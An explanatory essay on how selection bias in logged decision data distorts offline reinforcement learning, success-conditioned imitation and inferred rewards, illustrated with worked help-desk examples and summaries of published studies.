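# Selection effects in logged decision data and the values learned from them

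## How does an episode come to be in a log, and how can it go missing?

A decision log records choices and their outcomes, such as treatments and recoveries, recommendations and clicks, or a chatbot's answers and the ratings people gave them. Many machine-learning systems learn from such logs, either how to act or what people value. Few logs are complete. Some episodes are never recorded, others are discarded, and many are recorded without an outcome. If the missing episodes resembled the rest, losing them would only make estimates less precise. Often they differ, and a system can then learn with great confidence that a bad option is a good one. Statisticians call this selection bias. Qiu, Kovačević and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Holistic Understanding of Selection Bias for Causal Effect Identification*, define it broadly as any preferential inclusion that makes the data's distribution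 differ from the population's.

At an internet provider's telephone help desk, a customer calls because the connection has dropped, a staff member tries one or two fixes, and the call ends with the connection working or not. One such call, from the first complaint to the result, is an *episode*, also called a trajectory. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, when the router's light is red, a policy might be to restart it remotely with probability 0.7 and send an engineer with probability 0.3. The staff's habits, written as such a rule, are the *logging policy*, because their decisions produced the log. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) call this the behavior policy in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* and allow that it may be unknown. With human staff it usually is, because nobody recorded the probabilities.

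The *return* is the total reward over an episode. If the provider gives 10 points for a restored connection and subtracts 1 for every ten minutes on the phone, a twenty-minute call that restores the connection has a return of 8. *Offline reinforcement learning* means using only last year's calls to find a policy with a high return, without trying anything new on live customers. This is clearly attractive in medicine or driving, where trying things out is dangerous.

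Often nobody has set the points in advance, so they have to be inferred from people's judgments or behaviour. To build a *reward model*, supervisors compare pairs of calls and pick the one that went better, and a model is trained on their choices to score any call. In the common Bradley–Terry version, the gap between two scores determines the probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring call, so a gap of one point means about 73%. *Inverse reinforcement learning* uses behaviour instead. If experienced staff regularly hang up after fifteen minutes with the fault unsolved, the method searches for a scheme of points under which hanging up is sensible. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, distinguish this from imitation, which copies the behaviour directly, and warn that the inferred reward is not unique, because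 different assumptions lead to different rewards. Success conditioning, which imitates only the calls that ended well, needs no points.

### Where selection acts

The *selection rule* is whatever determines whether an episode ends up in the training data. An episode's *selection probability* is the chance that an episode with its features and outcome is included. In practice, several rules apply one after another, and different people are responsible for each.

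Selection begins with the choice of action, before anyone records anything. A call shows what followed the fix that the staff tried, but no log contains the result of the other fix. *The risks of risk assessment* (2024) retells a well-known medical case. Researchers built a model to predict death among patients hospitalised with pneumonia, so that doctors could treat the low-risk ones as outpatients. The model linked asthma to *lower* risk, because patients with asthma had often received intensive hospital care, which worked. Its estimates were of risk "under current care", and the data did not show how these patients would do with less of it. If a hospital had used the model to send them home, it would have removed the care that produced their good results.

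Next, somebody has to record the episode. *Target Trial Emulation and Bias Through Missing Eligibility Data* concerns palivizumab, an antibody drug given to at-risk infants to prevent respiratory infections that could put them in hospital. Some records lacked the information needed to decide whether a child was eligible for the study. Analysing only the children with complete records creates a false link between the factors that cause the gaps, which distorts the estimated effect of the drug.

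An analyst may also drop episodes after the outcomes are known. *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (2026), a study that predicts the course of asthma, excluded every patient who died during follow-up or used one of the biologic drugs for severe asthma. The researchers wanted a population with mild to moderate disease, and a patient who dies during follow-up has no clear label. They acknowledge that the exclusions can tilt the data towards milder courses and weaken the associations with the worst outcomes. This disclosure is useful because a later user of the cleaned file would find no trace of the excluded patients in it.

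A record can remain in the log after all this and still lack its label, the entry that matters. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, tests were scarce, and infection status was known only for people who got one. Griffith, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity*, compared the tested members of UK Biobank, a large British health study, with the rest of its participants. The tested group differed in genetic, behavioural, cardiovascular and demographic traits, among others. A study of infection risk that includes only tested people therefore partly measures what makes people likely to get tested.

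Other logs hold only what people chose to send in. Griffith and colleagues describe a British app through which members of the public reported their symptoms and medicines. Users on ACE inhibitors, a common blood-pressure drug, were twice as likely to report symptoms that pointed to COVID-19, even after adjustment for age, weight, diabetes and heart disease. In an earlier, smaller batch of the same data, the odds ratio was above four. Among users who had been tested, the drug appeared mildly protective. The drug's effect would not have changed between batches, and the app study's researchers found that non-random participation was enough to explain the association. The direction of the bias is hard to predict, because people on heart medicine may watch their health closely and report more, while the sickest may be in hospital and report nothing.

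### A ranking reversed

Suppose staff at the help desk have two fixes for the same fault, A and B, and use each 500 times. They flip a coin to choose which fix each caller gets, so the two groups of callers are alike. A works in 60% of cases and B in 40%. The desk records every success. When A fails, the call mostly stays with the desk, which records 90% of these failures. When B fails, staff usually pass the caller to the engineers, who close the case in a different system, so only 20% of these failures reach the desk's log.

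| | Fix A | Fix B |
|---|---|---|
| Calls made | 500 | 500 |
| Successes, all recorded | 300 | 200 |
| Failures | 200 | 300 |
| Failures recorded | 180 | 60 |
| Calls in the log | 480 | 260 |
| True success rate | 60% | 40% |
| Success rate in the log | 62.5% | 76.9% |

Anyone who reads the log will conclude that B is by far the better fix, even though every entry is true.

In any log, as in the table, the share of each kind of episode is its true frequency times its selection probability, divided by the sum of these products over all kinds. Failed B calls make up 30% of all calls and have a selection probability of 0.2, which gives 0.06. The products for the four kinds of call (A or B, success or failure) add up to 0.74, so failed B calls make up about 8% of the log instead of 30%. This calculation doesn't depend on sample size. With a million calls, B's figure in the log would still be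 76.9%, only measured more precisely.

### Three kinds of missingness

In 1976 the statistician Donald Rubin classified missing data by what the gaps depend on, and his scheme is still the standard one. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (Mohan and Pearl, 2018) explains it with a school survey in which some pupils' weights are missing. If pupils lose their questionnaires by accident, the data are *missing completely at random*, because the gaps are unrelated to any variable, recorded or not. If older teenagers rebelliously refuse to answer, the data are *missing at random*, because the gaps depend on age, which the school has on file for everyone, and are random within each age group. If obese pupils don't report their weight because they are embarrassed, the data are *missing not at random*, because the gaps depend on the missing value itself. Data are also missing not at random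 when the gaps depend on something else that wasn't recorded. Several statisticians have reasonably complained that "missing at random" is a misnomer, since the gaps are random only after accounting for the recorded data.

Suppose the help desk's telephone exchange logs every call and the fix that staff tried, so that only the outcome can be missing.

| What the gaps depend on | A: successes / known outcomes | B: successes / known outcomes |
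|---|---|---|
| Nothing: 74% of outcomes survive | 222 / 370 = 60% | 148 / 370 = 40% |
| The fix: 90% survive for A, 20% for B | 270 / 450 = 60% | 40 / 100 = 40% |
| The fix and the outcome, as above | 300 / 480 = 62.5% | 200 / 260 = 76.9% |

When the gaps depend on the fix alone, the data are missing at random, and the success rate for each fix comes out right even though 80% of B's outcomes are missing. But pooling the two fixes gives 310 successes in 550 known outcomes, or 56%, when the true figure over all 1,000 calls is 50%. An analyst can correct this by calculating the rate for each fix separately and weighting it by that fix's share of the calls, which the exchange recorded as half each. Propensity weighting, which counts each observed record in inverse proportion to its chance of being observed, gives the same result here. Dumelle, Trangucci and colleagues (2025), in *Missing data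 in ecology*, explain that statisticians call such gaps "ignorable" in the narrow sense that an analyst who uses the recorded facts properly need not model why the rest is missing. In the last row of the table, the analyst cannot skip that modelling.

The two situations can look identical. Suppose B succeeds in 76.9% of its 500 calls and the exchange lost 240 of the outcomes by accident. The log would hold the same 200 successes and 60 failures as before. Dumelle and colleagues consider assumptions about the cause of missingness hard, if not impossible, to check directly. Mohan and Pearl are more hopeful. They draw the suspected reasons for the gaps as a causal diagram, and some diagrams imply patterns in the surviving data that an analyst can test for. But a log that records only an action and an outcome has no such pattern to test, so the answer has to come from outside the log, for instance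 from somebody who knows that failed B calls go to the engineers.

### Collider bias

In the last row, both the fix and the outcome affect whether an episode is in the log. Statisticians call a variable with two causes a *collider* because two arrows meet at it in a causal diagram. If an analysis includes only cases where the collider has a particular value, the two causes become associated even when they are otherwise unrelated.

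*Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes* uses the example of an ear, nose and throat clinic, which I illustrate here with invented numbers. In a town of 1,000 people, one in ten has an ear infection and one in ten has a throat infection, independently. So 10 people have both, 90 have only an ear infection, 90 have only a throat infection, and 810 have neither. Everyone with an infection goes to the clinic. Of the 100 patients with an ear infection, 10 also have a throat infection, the same 10% as in the town. All 90 patients without an ear infection have a throat infection, because they would not be there otherwise. A doctor who saw only these patients could wrongly conclude that ear infections protect against throat infections.

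In confounding, which is more familiar, a common *cause* of two things makes them move together, and comparing cases that are alike on that cause removes the bias. Comparing cases that are alike on a common effect, called a collider, produces bias. With a selected log, this happens even if nobody intends it. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* points out that a study can include only the people present in its sample, so the analysis conditions on the collider from the start. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, found plenty of work on confounding in reinforcement learning but very little on selection, which they called relatively underexplored.

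Unlike the infections, the two fixes at the help desk start with a real association, and selection changes its strength and, here, its sign. Over all calls, the odds of success are 300 to 200 for A and 200 to 300 for B, so A's odds are 2.25 times B's. Recording multiplies this ratio by 0.2/0.9, the recording rate for B's failures divided by the rate for A's, so in the log A's odds are half of B's. With 90% of A's failures on record, the order flips once the desk records fewer than 40% of B's. If the desk had lost half of the failures under both fixes, the multiplier would have been 1, and the log would have shown success rates of 75% for A and 57% for B, both too high but in the right order. Griffith and colleagues show more generally that selection creates no association between two causes when their effects on selection are exactly multiplicative.

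Researchers disagree about how often real selection is that lopsided. Banack, Mayeda and colleagues (2024) report in *Collider stratification bias II* that the bias is typically below 5% when selection depends only on background causes of the two variables, though it can reach 10 to 25% if those causes are very common or interact. When both variables affect selection directly, as the fix and the outcome do at the help desk, the bias can be as large as that from ordinary confounding.

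Selection bias can also arise without a collider. Qiu and colleagues imagine a government that opens free fitness centres and measures the benefit to heart health through a long, voluntary online survey. Most of the people who reply are well-off, and they gain little because they could already afford to exercise. The survey's estimate may be accurate for the people who answered and still badly understate the benefit for the country.

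## What does imitating successful episodes teach when nothing is missing?

Suppose the help desk repairs its records, so the log now holds all 1,000 calls and their outcomes. Fix A worked in 300 of its 500 calls, and fix B in 200 of its 500. A manager pulls out the 500 successful calls and tells trainees to copy what the staff did in them. Staff used A in 300 of those calls, so trainees who copy exactly will use A in 60% of calls, compared with the staff's 50%. Their success rate will be 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 40% = 52%, up from the staff's 50%.

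The trainees improve even though the manager discarded half of the log, because the manager applied the same rule to both fixes, keeping every successful call and discarding the rest. But the improvement is small. Anyone who compared the two success rates would use A every time and succeed on 60% of calls.

### From a desired outcome to an action

Success conditioning is the most common case of *outcome-conditioned learning*, which means choosing an outcome and then acting as the logged agent did in episodes that reached it. Most reinforcement learning predicts the reward that an action will bring. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposed predicting an action from the desired reward instead.

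Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a working algorithm. Their agent receives a command such as "collect 8 points in the next 20 steps". With a small log, it could choose its action by counting. It would find every logged stretch that began in the present situation, lasted 20 steps and earned 8 points. If 70% of these began with a restart, it would restart with probability 0.7. Most real logs contain few exact matches, so the researchers train a neural network to fill the gaps. They pick a moment in a logged episode, work out what reward followed, and give the network that reward as the command. The network learns to output the action that the agent took at that moment. A poor episode is still useful as a correct example of how to earn a low return.

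To push the agent towards high returns, they keep only the best episodes so far and set new commands at or slightly above the average return of the top ones. They warn that choosing commands this way assumes the agent can reliably repeat the returns it has seen, which isn't true in every random environment.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to fixed logs in *Decision Transformer*, using a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. They wrote each episode as a sequence of situations and actions and inserted the *return-to-go*, the reward still to come, before each situation. A twenty-minute help-desk call with a return of 8 starts with a return-to-go of 8. If the first ten minutes bring a reward of −1, the return-to-go is then 9. The network learns to predict each logged action from the entries before it. An operator gives the trained model a desired return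 as its first return-to-go, then subtracts each reward from that target as the model acts, until the episode ends.

On simulated walking and running tasks, where 100 is an expert's score, the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a leading method that uses deliberately pessimistic estimates of each action's value, averaged 63.9, and copying the whole log averaged 46.4. Chen and colleagues also tried copying only the top 10%, 25% or 40% of the log by return. On most tasks, the Decision Transformer was about as good as the best of these filters, which suggests that much of its advantage came from concentrating on good episodes. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that the Decision Transformer's performance follows the requested return up to roughly the best return in the log, and drops sharply if the operator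 asks for more.

Developers of language models often use a simpler procedure. They have a model write many answers, keep the ones that pass a test or please a rater, and train the model further on those. Each answer is an episode, the text so far is the situation, and the next word or word fragment is the action.

### The success-conditioned policy

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, analyses what all of these methods have in common. Write π₀ for the logging policy and π₊ for the policy that imitates its successes. In situation *s*, let *Q(s, a)* be the chance of eventual success after action *a*, and *V(s)* the chance of success averaged over the actions that the logging policy takes. The chance that the agent takes action *a* and then succeeds is π₀(*a*|*s*) × *Q(s, a)*. Bayes' rule divides this by the overall chance of success to give the probability of the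 action among successes:

π₊(*a*|*s*) = π₀(*a*|*s*) × *Q(s, a)* / *V(s)*

The new probability of an action is its old probability times its success rate divided by the average success rate. For fix A, that is 0.5 × 0.6/0.5 = 0.6, which matches the count above. An action with an average success rate keeps its probability, and an action that never appears in the log stays at zero.

In a longer episode, the formula applies at every step, but *Q* depends on what the logging policy does afterwards. If staff usually mishandle the call after a remote restart, restarting will have a low success rate, even if a more careful colleague could have finished the job.

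### A small step in a safe direction

Russo's main result is that this formula exactly solves a *trust-region* optimisation problem. Predictions from a log are fairly good for policies that resemble the logging policy, but less reliable for very different policies, which lead to situations the log rarely covers. Trust-region methods therefore look for the policy with the greatest predicted improvement within a limited distance of the current one. An engineer sets this limit in most such methods, but in success conditioning it is determined automatically by the data.

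The distance here is the *chi-squared divergence*, which is the sum over all actions of the squared change in probability divided by the old probability. For the trainees, that gives 0.1²/0.5 + 0.1²/0.5 = 0.04. Because of the division, the same change in probability adds more to the distance when the action is rare. Raising an action's probability from 1% to 2% adds 0.01, while raising it from 50% to 51% adds only 0.0002.

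The limit comes from *action-influence*, which measures how much the choice of action affects success. It is the square of the standard deviation of the actions' success rates divided by their mean, with each action weighted by how often the logging policy chooses it. The fixes have success rates of 60% and 40%, so the standard deviation is 0.1, the mean is 0.5, and the action-influence is 0.2² = 0.04. When episodes pass through many situations, Russo adds up the distances and the action-influences across situations, giving more weight to those that successful episodes visit often.

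Both numbers are 0.04 because, as Russo proves, the policy change and the action-influence are equal in every situation. Both also equal the relative improvement, which is 0.04 here because the trainees' success rate rose by 0.02 from 0.5. In longer episodes, this improvement is the gain from using the new policy for one decision and then returning to the old one. Using the new policy throughout gains at least as much.

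Exact success conditioning therefore never lowers the success rate. Suppose a trainee makes only the first decision in a call and then hands over to regular staff. The trainee favours actions with above-average success rates, so on average the call goes at least as well as before. The same argument applies if the trainee also makes the second decision, and so on to the end of the call. Russo's corollary states that the success rate strictly rises, but the proof shows only that it doesn't fall. If all actions succeed equally often, the policy doesn't change, so the success rate stays the same.

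The theorem assumes that episodes are selected only for success and that the learner reproduces π₊ exactly, so small samples and imperfect training can still do harm.

Even when everything is exact, the gain from imitating successes can be tiny. Russo gives the example of two slot machines that pay out with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. The logging policy plays each half the time and wins 50% of the time. Of its wins, 49.5% come from the first machine and 50.5% from the second, so the new policy plays the machines in those proportions. Its success rate is 0.495² + 0.505² = 0.50005, a gain of 0.00005. Always playing the better machine would gain 0.005, a hundred times as much. The action-influence is only 0.0001, because you learn almost nothing about which machine was played from knowing that the play won.

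Russo suggests using the policy change as a diagnostic, because a small change means a small improvement. A developer can calculate the change by comparing the old and new models' action probabilities in situations from successful episodes, whereas measuring the improvement directly would require new episodes with new labels.

A team can also repeat the procedure, collecting new episodes with each new policy. Brun and Sun (2026) prove in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that, under fairly mild conditions, the policies approach the best policy that uses only actions the first one sometimes took. At the help desk, each round multiplies the odds of choosing A by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so the trainees would use A in 99% of calls after 12 rounds. With the slot machines, the multiplier is about 1.02, so reaching 99% takes 230 rounds.

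For tasks with many steps, Brun and Sun's worst-case bound is much slower than those for standard methods. They see an advantage in this caution because it avoids drastic changes in behaviour.

### Copying the action without the luck

A call's success depends on both what the staff do and luck, such as a fault that clears by itself, so success is a collider. Successful calls in which staff chose a poor fix are especially likely to have been lucky. A trainee who copies the fix from such a call may fail, because the next fault may not clear by itself.

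Luck also affects which situations appear in the successful episodes. Suppose the router's light turns green in half of all calls and stays red in the other half, whatever staff do. Suppose also that 90% of green-light calls end well, but only 10% of red-light calls do. Then red-light calls make up 10% of the successful calls that trainees learn from, but half of the calls they will handle.

This does no harm if they learn the right probabilities for both lights, but they have few examples of what to do at a red one. Russo's bound on the loss from imperfect learning grows with the square root of this ratio. The problem disappears when an action fully determines the next situation, as when a language model adds a word to a text.

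A more serious problem arises when people ask for a particular return. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, describe an agent that took each of three options in a third of the logged episodes. One option always returns 1. Another is a gamble that returns 1 half the time and an average of −6 otherwise, for an overall average of −2.5. The third is also a gamble, but it never returns exactly 1.

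A learner asked for a return of 1 imitates the episodes that returned 1. The safe option returned 1 every time and the first gamble half the time, so two-thirds of these episodes contain the safe option and one-third contain the gamble. The learner will therefore gamble a third of the time. Its average return is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17, when always choosing the safe option would have returned 1. The episodes it imitates include none of the gamble's losses.

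More data doesn't help, because the proportions stay the same. Paster and colleagues tested this on a simplified version of 2048, a puzzle in which new tiles appear at random. A Decision Transformer won about 57% of games, against 70% for CQL, and did no better with the full log of five million steps than with 5% of it. They argue that earlier tests hid the problem because most standard tasks involve little or no chance. If nothing is random, repeating the actions that once earned a high return will earn it again.

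Their solution, ESPER, sorts episodes into groups so that an episode's group doesn't depend on its luck, then labels each episode with its group's average return. In the gambling example, all episodes with the first gamble would get the label −2.5, including the winning ones, so a request for 1 would lead only to the safe option. ESPER won 81% of the 2048 games. But it needs a reasonably good model of how the environment behaves, and its training is sensitive to the settings.

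Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, object that ESPER neglects randomness in rewards and can merge very different behaviours that have the same average return. In their example, one action has a 1% chance of yielding a reward of 100, and another always yields 10. A learner given a target of 100 will always choose the first action and receive 1 on average. Like ESPER, their method separates what the agent controls from what it doesn't, but it requires the label to carry no information about chance events in either the rewards or the situations.

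### When asking for a high return is enough

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, set out three conditions under which the learner comes close to the return it is asked for:

- The requested return occurs in the log with at least some probability α from every starting point.
- The environment is nearly deterministic, so that each action has its usual result except with a small probability ε.
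- The target is updated consistently, by subtracting each reward as it arrives.

The shortfall is then at most ε(1/α + 2)*H*², where *H* is the number of steps in an episode. With no randomness, ε and the shortfall are both zero. With some randomness, rare returns are risky targets because a small α makes the bound large.

In one of their examples, with ε set to 0.1, one action always gives a reward of 0.9, while the other gives 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. The logging policy chooses each action half the time. Only the second action ever gives 1, so a learner conditioned on a reward of 1 always chooses it and averages 0.1 instead of 0.9.

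Asking for 0.9 would solve that case, but in another of their examples no target works. Returns are either 0 or 1. A good action succeeds 90% of the time, but the logging policy takes it in only 10% of episodes. In the other 90%, it takes a bad action that succeeds 10% of the time. Successes with each action therefore make up 9% of all episodes, so imitating the successes means choosing each action half the time. This succeeds 50% of the time, far below the 90% that the good action would give, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues count it as a failure. But the logging policy succeeded only 18% of the time, so by Russo's standard it is a large improvement. The researchers agree on the mathematics but judge the method against different goals.

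A lack of suitable episodes can be a problem even without randomness. In one deterministic example, the learner chooses correctly only when given a target return that fewer than one in ten billion 20-step episodes reach. *Dynamic programming*, the standard alternative, needs data only on the individual steps. It estimates the value of each situation from what can follow it, so it can combine the good parts of different episodes, which researchers call *stitching*.

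In this example, the day shift finds faults correctly but applies the wrong fix, and the night shift fixes faults that somebody has already found. Every day-shift call fails, so a filter for success removes all the examples of how to find a fault. Dynamic programming would assign a high value to a found fault, because the night shift fixes it. Combining parts of different episodes in this way is called stitching, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists the inability to do it as the central limitation of Decision Transformers.

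In experiments by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, methods based on dynamic programming did better than return-conditioned methods on most of the benchmark datasets, especially mazes that required stitching. Return-conditioned methods did well on a hand-manipulation task with only 25 human demonstrations, most of them good. That dataset covered few situations, and one of the dynamic-programming methods became unstable on it.

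### Several goals at once

Russo's guarantee applies to a single definition of success. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) shows that imitation can make a policy worse when the same log is used for several goals.

Suppose the help desk tells staff to aim for a quick repair in half of the calls and a lasting one in the other half. Staff use fix A in 90% of the calls where they aim for a quick repair and fix B in 90% of the others. A gives a quick repair 60% of the time and B 40%, so staff who aim for a quick repair achieve one in 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40% = 58% of calls. The manager then pools all the calls and picks out every quick repair, including those from calls where staff were aiming for a lasting one. Staff used each fix in half of all calls, so A accounts for 60% of the quick repairs. Trainees who imitate these calls therefore use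 A 60% of the time and achieve a quick repair in only 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 40% = 52% of calls.

The imitation step did improve on the pooled behaviour, which would have given 50%. The loss came from pooling, which discarded what the staff already knew about each goal. Eysenbach and colleagues constructed an example in which the loss was about 13%, and they prove that repeating the procedure can make a policy steadily worse.

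Their remedy is to use the successes only to work out how much each action's probability should rise or fall, then apply that change to the original policy for the goal in question. At the help desk, this raises the use of A for quick repairs from 90% to 93% and the success rate from 58% to 58.6%.

On a standard set of goal-reaching tasks, the remedy produced a median gain of only 3%. The median gain was 149% when the researchers made the logged actions more lopsided, and 62% when they made the goals more lopsided. Pooling is harmless if different goals call for similar actions or arise in different situations. Eysenbach and colleagues confirm that the problem disappears if the agent always pursues one goal while collecting data, so their result is compatible with Russo's.

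### High thresholds as proxy rewards

Russo answers the luck problem by arguing that people often condition on the wrong kind of success. In the gambling example, success meant a return of exactly 1. The logging policy achieved this half the time, and the imitator achieves it 83% of the time. So the guarantee holds, but for a goal that ignores how much the gamble loses when it fails.

When returns vary by degree, we can define success without changing the goal. We rescale the returns to lie between 0 and 1 and count each episode as a success with a probability equal to its rescaled return, so an episode with a rescaled return of 0.8 has an 80% chance of being kept. The success rate then equals the average rescaled return, so Russo's guarantee applies to the return itself.

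In practice, people more often keep every episode above some threshold. Russo treats this as a *proxy reward*, a measurable stand-in for what is actually wanted, and his Proposition 7.1 compares the resulting gains in true return, one decision at a time:

gain with the proxy / gain with the faithful rule = √(action-influence under the proxy / true action-influence) × correlation

The correlation is between how good the actions are by the proxy and by the true return. A threshold can therefore help by separating the actions more sharply, but if it ranks them wrongly, the correlation is negative and the policy gets worse.

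Russo illustrates this with 100 slot machines, which the logging policy plays equally often. Ninety-nine of them pay 0.5 on average, with many results near 0 or 1. The last one pays 0.9 on average, and its results are rarely far from that. In Russo's version, the 99 machines differ in how extreme their results are. The table shows what happens if all 99 have the middle shape in his range.

| Which plays are kept | Best machine's share of kept plays | Imitator's average return |
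|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1.0% | 0.504 |
| Each with a probability equal to its return | 1.8% | 0.507 |
| Those with a return above 0.8 | 3.0% | 0.512 |
| Those with a return above 0.99 | 0.2% | 0.501 |

The best machine exceeds 0.8 in 92% of plays, compared with 30% for the others. A threshold of 0.8 therefore favours the best machine, and the gain is 2.6 times as large as with the faithful rule. But the best machine exceeds 0.99 in only 1.5% of plays, compared with 6.4% for the volatile machines. At that threshold, the imitator learns to favour the volatile machines and does worse than the logging policy.

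This explains the failures, but it doesn't show a developer where to put the threshold. The policy change, Russo's easily computed diagnostic, isn't enough to choose it either, because it is about 0.006 both for the faithful rule, which raises the average return by 0.003, and for the threshold of 0.99, which lowers it by 0.003. To tell them apart, the developer would have to estimate each machine's average return, and anyone who can do that reliably could choose the best machine directly.

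## What is learned when episodes are kept for reasons other than success?

The manager who imitated successful calls had access to all of them. Suppose instead that the help desk asks staff to submit calls that ended well, and trainees copy the submitted calls. Staff submit no failures. They submit only 20% of Fix A's successes because the fix is routine, but 90% of Fix B's because it takes some ingenuity and people like to show it off when they get it to work.

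| | Fix A | Fix B |
|---|---|---|
| Calls made | 500 | 500 |
| Successes | 300 | 200 |
| Share of successes submitted | 20% | 90% |
| Calls submitted | 60 | 180 |
| Submitted calls as a share of all calls | 12% | 36% |

Of the 240 submitted calls, 180 used B, so trainees who copy them will use B 75% of the time. Their success rate will be 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 40% = 45%, below the staff's 50%. The manager has little reason to suspect this, because every call in the file ended well.

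### The selection rule acts as a reward

Russo proved that imitating successes never lowers the success rate, and the trainees' result doesn't contradict this. His proof works for any yes-or-no event whose probability depends on what happens in the episode. He applies it to success and to stand-ins for success, such as a return above a threshold. His paper doesn't apply it to the event "somebody kept this episode", but the same proof works if that event replaces success.

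Let *K(s, a)* be the chance that an episode is kept after action *a* in situation *s*, and *K(s)* the same chance averaged over the actions that the logging policy takes. Bayes' rule then gives the policy that imitates kept episodes:

π_kept(*a*|*s*) = π₀(*a*|*s*) × *K(s, a)* / *K(s)*

For fix B, that is 0.5 × 0.36/0.24 = 0.75, which matches the count above. When people submit only successes, *K(s, a)* is the action's success rate times the share of its successes that they submit. A succeeds 1.5 times as often as B, but staff submit B's successes 4.5 times as often as A's, so the trainees favour B. The trainees would have favoured A only if staff had submitted more than 60% of A's successes.

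Russo's guarantee now applies to the chance that a call is kept. Staff submitted 24% of all calls. If they submitted the trainees' calls at the same rates, they would submit 0.25 × 12% + 0.75 × 36% = 30%. The keeping rates of 12% and 36% have a mean of 24% and a standard deviation of 12 points, so the action-influence is (12/24)² = 0.25, and the chance of being kept rises by exactly a quarter. The trainees have become better at producing calls that staff tend to submit.

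For a single decision, selection lowers true success exactly when the actions it favours tend to be the less successful ones. This follows from a formula in Russo's proof about proxy rewards, in which the change in true success from changing one decision equals the covariance between the actions' success rates and their keeping rates, divided by the average keeping rate. A's success rate is 10 points above average and its keeping rate is 12 points below, and B's figures are the reverse. The covariance is therefore −0.1 × 0.12 = −0.012, and dividing by the average keeping rate of 0.24 gives −0.05, the five points that the trainees lost.

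This also undermines Russo's recommended diagnostic of measuring how far the policy has moved. The trainees' policy change is 0.25, compared with 0.04 when the manager had every successful call. A developer who mistook the submitted calls for a complete set of successes would infer a 25% relative improvement and expect a success rate of 62.5%.

The selection rule resembles a reward in another way. Russo shows that if a learner collects fresh episodes after each small training step on its successes, each step goes in the same direction as a step of REINFORCE, a standard algorithm for increasing reward. When episodes are kept for a reason other than success, the algorithm is maximising a reward of 1 for each kept episode and 0 for every other. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes the same relationship for whole episodes. Fine-tuning a language model on its positively rewarded answers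 fits a distribution in which each answer's original probability is multiplied by its reward. If the reward is the selection probability, this is the distribution of kept answers.

The guarantee requires that whether an episode is kept depends on what happens in it. Suppose experienced staff always use A and submit 90% of their calls, while new staff always use B and submit 10% of theirs, whatever the result. If each group handles half the calls, 90% of the submitted calls will use A. Trainees who copy these calls will use A too, but as new staff they will still submit only 10% of their own. A is associated with submission in the log only because experienced staff both use A and submit more of their calls.

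### Selecting again and again

If trainees' calls go through the same submission process and a new group copies the results, the odds of choosing B triple with each new group, because B calls are kept at three times the rate of A calls. B's share rises from 75% to 90% and then to 96%, and the success rate falls towards 40%.

Something similar can happen with image generators. Midjourney and similar services offer four images for each request, and the user picks one to enlarge. A public dataset called JourneyDB collects the enlarged images, so a later model trained on it learns from the users' choices. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when developers repeatedly retrain a model on such choices. It assumes the user picks each image with probability proportional to e^*r*, where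 *r* is how much the user likes it. As the number of images on offer grows, the retrained model's probability for each image approaches its old probability times e^*r*, divided by the average of e^*r*. This is the formula for imitating kept episodes, with e^*r* as the keeping rate. With only four images on offer, one round of retraining can't make any image more than four times as likely.

Ferbach and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In each round, their model generated 50,000 images and a simulated user kept 2,500. When the user preferred images that a classifier recognised as aeroplanes, aeroplanes came to dominate the generated images within ten rounds. In a second experiment, the user preferred images that the classifier labelled with high confidence, whatever their class. The class proportions still became more and more unequal, because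 the classifier's confidence was higher for some classes than for others. A selection rule can therefore favour a characteristic that isn't one of its criteria. When the training data contained two real photographs for every selected image, the class proportions stayed roughly equal, while the images' average score rose and then levelled off.

These experiments hold the user's taste fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lets taste drift towards what the model shows. If training uses only selected images, whichever image has an early advantage eventually displaces the others, so the result depends on the starting point. With enough outside reference data in every round, the system settles at the same point wherever it starts.

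### How selection enters an inferred reward

In the maximum-entropy form of inverse reinforcement learning, introduced by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, people usually choose good options but sometimes choose worse ones. When actions have predictable results, the probability of an episode is

P(episode) = e^*R* / *Z*

where *R* is the episode's total reward and *Z* is the sum of e^*R* over all possible episodes, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Equally rewarding episodes are equally likely, and each extra point of reward makes an episode about 2.7 times as likely.

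Now let *k* be the episode's selection probability. Ziebart and colleagues don't include selection, but Bayes' rule adds it in one line. Multiply the probability of each episode by *k*, and rescale so that the total is 1:

P(episode | kept) = e^*R* × *k* / *Z′* = e^(*R* + ln *k*) / *Z′*

This has the same form as the original model, with *R* + ln *k* where *R* used to be. A method that assumes it is seeing every episode will therefore infer the true reward plus the logarithm of the selection probability. (It may also add a constant to every episode's reward, which changes none of the probabilities.)

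For example, a driver finds two routes to the airport equally good and takes each 100 times. The log keeps 90 trips on the first route and 10 on the second. Under the model, odds of nine to one mean a reward difference of ln 9, or about 2.2. If each minute of driving lowers the reward by one point, the second route will look as bad as one that takes 2.2 minutes longer than the first.

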